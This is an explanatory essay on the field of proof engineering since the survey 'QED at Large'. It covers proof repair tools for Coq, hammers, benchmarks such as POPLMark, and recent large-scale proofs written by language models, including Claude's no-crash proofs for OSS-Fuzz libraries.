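DEVOID first finds functions that convert a list to a vector paired with its length, and back. It then proves that the two types are equivalent by showing that converting in either direction and back returns the original value, so the engineer doesn't have to write that proof. Finally, it transforms functions and proofs about lists into ones about vectors.

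*Zero-Cost Coercions for Program and Proof Reuse* (2018) covers the same two types, lists and vectors, in the language Cedille. Converting a vector of length n to a plain list drops the length from its type, so the list has to come with a constraint that its length is n. Because of such constraints, defining vector functions from list functions takes more effort than the reverse.

*Equivalences for Free!*, a rival tool for Coq, handles many more pairs of types than DEVOID, but its users have to supply more of the proofs themselves, and the functions it generates are inefficient. DEVOID's output is small and fast, but it supports only a narrow class of changes.

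### Interfaces and cost estimates

Early proof assistants had a bare command line, where the user typed a command and the computer printed the remaining goals. In the 1990s developers began to write separate interfaces that exchange messages with the proof assistant. One of them, Proof General for the Emacs editor, was still popular with Coq users in 2019. Newer environments such as Isabelle/jEdit can check some proofs while the user edits others. Ringer and colleagues found few interfaces that support project management well, and very few debugging tools.

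There is also little evidence about which interfaces help people. The survey cites some questionnaires, error analyses and focus groups. In the focus groups, users preferred proof assistants with a convenient interface and proof steps they could understand. Ringer and colleagues suggest that even counting the users of each interface over time would be useful. Research of this kind has since grown. *What's in a Proof?* (2025) studies experts using the verification languages F* and Verus, who found it hard to work without their usual tools. It also cites work by Shi and colleagues, who observed and interviewed 30 users of Rocq and Lean.

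The survey's productivity figures come almost entirely from seL4. Staples and colleagues found that effort grew in proportion to proof size, and Matichuk and colleagues found that proof size grew with the square of the size of the property. If both results held elsewhere, a property twice as large would take about four times the work. But the results describe one system and largely one team. To estimate effort this way, a manager would also need to know the size of the property before the project began.

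The survey also reports three lessons that Bourke and colleagues drew from large verification projects. Automation is crucial, people need tools that quickly find existing facts, and a shorter wait between editing and checking raises productivity even if the quick check is unsound. These are the judgements of experienced engineers, and nobody had measured how much effort each practice saves. The people who maintain the seL4 proofs also have trouble predicting how much work it will take to update a proof, which one of them called "a bit of a black art" on the seL4 mailing list.

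### What Coq users change, and later repair tools

Ringer and colleagues also note that nobody had good data on the changes proof engineers make in practice, a gap that matters for repair tools. Version histories miss most of these changes because people usually save a proof only once it works. In January 2020, Ringer, Sanchez-Stern, Grossman and Lerner presented REPLICA, a tool that records the missing steps by logging the commands a user's editor sends to Coq, including failed attempts. They used it to follow a group of Coq users for a month.

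*What's in a Proof?* reports that more than 75% of the proof attempts it studied required the user to rewrite definitions or specifications. The experts using F* and Verus showed a similar pattern. So proofs often break during development, before there is a finished system to maintain, and a tool that searches for a proof of a fixed theorem will often be working on the wrong theorem.

*Passport* (2022) reports that REPLICA's users renamed definitions in predictable and repetitive ways. One user, for example, renamed a constructor of a data type and then made the matching change in the name of a lemma that referred to it. Routine edits like this are good candidates for automation.

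*Proof Repair across Type Equivalences* (2020) extends PUMPKIN PATCH to changes in data types. Its method covers many more equivalences than DEVOID's, including the one between unary and binary numbers. The repaired proofs no longer refer to the old type, so the engineer can delete it. The tool also translates each repaired proof object back into a suggested tactic script, which is useful because people maintain scripts and seldom read proof objects. One of the paper's eight case studies starts from a change recorded by REPLICA. A new constructor is harder to handle than a change between equivalent types, because the proofs then need an argument for a case that the old ones did not cover.

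*Proof Repair* (Ringer 2021), the thesis that brings this research together, reports that the tools saved work on real Coq projects, both on past changes and in live use. It still describes proof engineering as "decades behind" software engineering in maintenance.

Some proofs break because the proof assistant changes. Coq's developers test proposed changes on other people's projects, and a failure may appear deep inside a large development that they have never seen. *Automatic Test-Case Reduction in Proof Assistants* (Gross, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that runs automatically when one of these tests fails and reduces the project to a small, standalone file that still shows the problem. The developers can then study the failure without installing the whole project, although they still have to decide whether to change Coq or ask the project to change its proofs.

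## What research did the survey call for, and who has taken it up?

Work on proof repair and on logging Coq users' edits answered two of the requests for research in "QED at Large". Most of what Ringer and colleagues write about future work is prediction, usually introduced by "we expect", rather than recommendation.

"QED at Large" predicted more tools for understanding proofs, such as one that finds a proof with tactics and then simplifies it for a human reader. It also predicted faster tactics, more shared tactic libraries, and further work on hammers for dependent type theory, which until recently nobody had known were possible. It expected ornaments to fit more smoothly into ordinary proof assistants, and homotopy type theory, in which a proof about one type carries over to any equivalent type, to "fundamentally change how people view proof reuse".

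"QED at Large" recommends better debugging support in tactic languages, because a chain of tactics often runs as a single step and the user can't see where it failed. It also calls for researchers to turn examples from projects like seL4 and the Raft proof into benchmarks for repair tools. It suggests that library maintainers could describe a library change once, and a tool could then fix the proofs of everyone who uses the library. Ringer and colleagues also saw much potential in general design principles, but noted that existing ones give little weight to whether people can understand a proof, which makes it harder to work together.

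In chapter eight, "QED at Large" calls for more borrowing from software engineering, including better continuous integration, package systems, error messages and debuggers. It also calls for proof assistants that non-experts can use. In 2019, small teams of highly trained researchers ran nearly all the large successful projects, often with close ties to the institution that developed the proof assistant.

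### What POPLMark showed about benchmarks

Proof engineering already had one well-known benchmark, the POPLMark challenge of 2005. It required machine-checked proofs about a small typed programming language, so that people could compare proof assistants on the same problems. By the survey's count, 15 solutions were still online and more than 300 papers had cited the challenge, but attention had narrowed to one of its problems, variable binding.

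Variable binding complicates proofs about programming languages. For example, the function that takes x and returns y is constant, but carelessly replacing y with x turns it into the function that returns its input. Every proof about substitution has to rule this out, and there are several competing ways to do it.

POPLMark also asked for components that could be reused across languages, which Ringer and colleagues say had still received too little attention. The Meta-Theory à la Carte framework lets a proof engineer assemble a language and its proofs from existing pieces, but adding effects, such as mutable state, still broke the existing proofs. A successor dealt with this problem.

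A benchmark can evidently lead to hundreds of papers while much of the research agenda it was meant to advance remains untouched. The risk is greater for proof maintenance, because researchers can easily collect finished theorems but not the messy sequence of edits that led to them.

### Design for many components

Large verification projects now combine components whose authors may never have spoken to each other, as Appel (2022), in *Coq’s Vibrant Ecosystem for Verification Engineering*, points out. His main design advice is to split a proof into two layers. One of his examples is a search tree in C, with a function that inserts a value v under a key i and another that looks values up. The specification has two equations:

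`lookup(insert(t, i, v), i) = v`

`i ≠ j → lookup(insert(t, i, v), j) = lookup(t, j)`

The C code walks down the tree in a loop and changes it through pointers. A direct proof would need a loop invariant that somehow expresses these equations. Appel instead proves that the C code does the same thing as a short functional program in Coq, and separately that the functional program satisfies the equations. The first proof is about pointers and memory and the second is about search trees, so people with different expertise can write them.

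Appel wants both proofs in the same proof assistant, because a theorem's meaning may change between logics and exporting difficult theorems is hard to sustain at scale. Ringer and colleagues list the same obstacle in chapter eight. Appel's advice avoids the problem for a team starting in Coq, but doesn't help a team that needs a result available only in Isabelle.

### Hammers

The survey's main baseline for automation comes from hammers, tools that pass a goal to automatic provers. A hammer typically has three parts:

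1. The premise selector picks facts from the library that may help. This is arguably the hardest job, since a library can hold 100,000 facts, and hammers usually do it with simple machine learning.
2. The translator rewrites the goal and the chosen facts in the more limited logic of the automatic provers.
3. The reconstructor uses the provers' answer to build a proof that the proof assistant's own kernel accepts. This step can fail even when a prover has succeeded.

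Ringer and colleagues try CoqHammer on the lemma that if joining a list `xs`, an element `y` and a list `zs` gives the one-element list `[w]`, then `xs` and `zs` are empty and `y` equals `w`. The solver Z3 finds a proof that needs one library fact, `List.app_eq_unit`. CoqHammer then prints a tactic call that names this fact, which the user pastes into the script. The proof then works without Z3, so nobody has to trust the solver.

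CoqHammer reproved 44.5% of the results in Coq's standard library. The rate was about 40% for HOL Light and reached 70% on some Isabelle benchmarks. Ringer and colleagues warn that these rates do not reflect practical use in evolving projects. A theorem in a finished library is true, someone has already found a convenient way to state it, and the lemmas it needs are probably there. A proof engineer in the middle of a project may have none of these advantages. A hammer's failure also doesn't indicate whether the goal is false, badly stated or just difficult.

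### From learned tactics to language models

The survey's section on proof repositories covers a different approach, in which a program learns from existing scripts which tactic to try next. By 2019 one such system could prove about 66% of the HOL4 standard library, or 69% with help from an automatic prover. Yang and Deng's system for Coq proved only around 12%, but it was tested on proofs from a large and varied set of projects, and the gap shows how much the choice of test affects the results.

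One project in Yang and Deng's dataset is Verdi, the framework for distributed systems. Lu and colleagues later tried the language model GPT-3.5 on Verdi's 579 theorems and collected 520 errors, a success rate of about 10%. The model often used induction in the right places but then failed to prove the individual cases. Hammers are good at those low-level steps, so the two methods looked complementary.

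Bayazıt, Li and Si (2025), in *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification*, returned to Verdi with newer models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini. They added 187 proofs about the basic library of the programming language Haskell, which the tool hs-to-coq had translated into Coq. They varied the information they gave the models about each theorem, which could include everything earlier in the same file and the statements of definitions and theorems from elsewhere that the original proof relied on.

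Either kind helped significantly, and the earlier part of the file mattered more for Verdi. The models did much better on short proofs, but they sometimes produced correct proofs of more than 20 tactics. Some proofs were concise and clever, while other attempts repeated one tactic until they failed.

The test is easier than real work because the models are given help from other files. To list what would help, Bayazıt and colleagues had to look at the finished human proof, so they had largely done the premise selector's job in advance. An engineer proving something new has no such list. The survey's warning about hammers applies here too. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the study shows more about what helps a model than about what models can do now.

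### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's Frontier Red Team and Theorem, a formal methods company, used the language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude had no human proofs to imitate. At least two of the researchers came from proof engineering. Jason Gross had worked on the tool that shrinks failing Coq projects, and Nickolai Zeldovich on the verified file system FSCQ.

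The libraries all belonged to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point that takes input and passes it to the library. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes how the team automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove in Rocq, formerly called Coq, that no input could make the program fail.

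The theorems cover 239 entry points. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they concern whether the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. They hold for inputs under 64 MB, in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

The proof attempts also revealed hundreds of bugs that earlier fuzzing of these libraries had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. These bugs are the most convincing part of the result for anyone who doubts that a no-crash theorem is useful.

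The guarantee is still narrow. A decompression library that returned the wrong data every time would satisfy it, provided it exited normally. The guarantee doesn't cover code that no fuzz test reaches. Working on compiled code removes the C compiler from the trusted computing base, but each theorem then applies to only one binary, and most people run these libraries on other processors, which use different binaries.

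OpenNET puts the proofs at about 180 million lines of Rocq in total, or some 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions. That is 33 lines of proof per instruction, whereas the original CompCert had 6.7 lines of specification and proof per line of compiler. The comparison is tempting but doesn't tell us much:

- One line of C usually becomes several instructions. At three instructions per line, Claude's ratio would be about 100 lines of proof per line of C.
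- CompCert's theorem is far stronger than a no-crash theorem.
- Leroy wrote his compiler in Coq's own language with the proof in mind. Claude had to work on machine code from programs whose authors had never planned for a proof.
- People had to write CompCert's scripts and keep them working, so they had every reason to keep them short. Nobody had to type Claude's.

### What cheap proofs make easier, and what they don't

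The clearest gain is in labour. category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a blockchain whose developers proved that any transaction the network accepts can pay its fees when it runs. The Rocq proof took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025. About a year later, the developers thought that AI agents could probably do over 95% of the work and cut the time to less than one week. This is an informed guess that they have not tested by redoing the proof.

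In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that writing proof scripts is among the best uses for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. A model can also use the error message to change its approach, whereas a hammer that runs out of time leaves the user with nothing.

Making proofs easier to produce may also make proof engineering more accessible to non-experts, though the evidence is mixed. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert at the research company Galois found that Claude could complete many complex steps alone but still needed a "project manager" to guide the whole formalisation. The project manager in this case was an expert, as were several of the people behind the no-crash proofs. Even so, the Galois expert thinks the result points to a world where experts aren't necessary.

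Kleppmann expects specifications to become the main difficulty, and Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say that this has already happened. They discuss an engineer at Anthropic who had Claude formalise a software package in the proof assistant Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but object that Claude also wrote the model and the specification, so the proof can't settle whether the code is correct. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that the human part is hard. But their argument is right, and it is the same point the survey makes about adequacy.

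The no-crash project supports them indirectly. It could cover 123 libraries because "does not crash" means the same thing for all of them and the fuzz tests had already defined the entry points, so nobody had to describe what each library is for. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to the published standard. That is a much stronger result, but it was possible only because a standard existed, and most software doesn't have one.

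Understanding and upkeep are harder to judge, and the best evidence comes from mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude, working largely autonomously, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard concluded that such machine-made proofs are now "robust enough to be built upon". Yet Anthropic says that the 13 million lines of Lean are not yet in a form that Mathlib, Lean's community library, would accept. They contain 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas that are local to the proof files.

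Both judgements can be true. To build on a theorem, people need only its statement and a proof that the kernel has checked. But half a million local lemmas are not much use in a shared library that has to last ten years, because people have to find things in it, remove duplicates and fix proofs when a definition changes.

The alternative is to discard proofs and have a model write new ones after each change. This could make brittleness much less important, and I expect many teams to try it for uniform properties such as "does not crash". It is less attractive when a change makes an invariant false, because someone then has to decide what the system should guarantee instead.

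Without such help, proofs can quickly fall out of date. Bayazıt and colleagues had to run their 2025 experiment on a version of Coq from April 2019, because most of the hs-to-coq code no longer works on later versions. Updating that code would be a fair test for a language model, and closer to what the survey asked for than proving finished theorems again.

### Who cites the survey

Crossref, which registers identifiers for scholarly works, listed 39 citations of *QED at Large* in June 2026. It counts only references that publishers deposit and match to the survey's identifier. OpenAlex, an open index of research, also draws on preprint servers and other repositories, so its totals usually differ. An index may split citations between the journal version and the preprint. In a field this small, citation counts are a weak measure of influence.

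Appel opens his paper, an invited talk, with the survey's remark that key design principles often appear in less standard places, such as invited talks. He refers readers to the survey for background on what a logical framework for verification should provide, then asks what happens once people have used such frameworks for several years.

Ringer and coauthors have used "QED at Large" as a source of research problems, as Ringer did with the study of Coq users and the later repair tools. This work is a real response to the survey's agenda, though not an independent one. Ringer has also advised readers not to treat the survey as the sole authority on the field, which is sensible because it stops just before language models began to write proofs.
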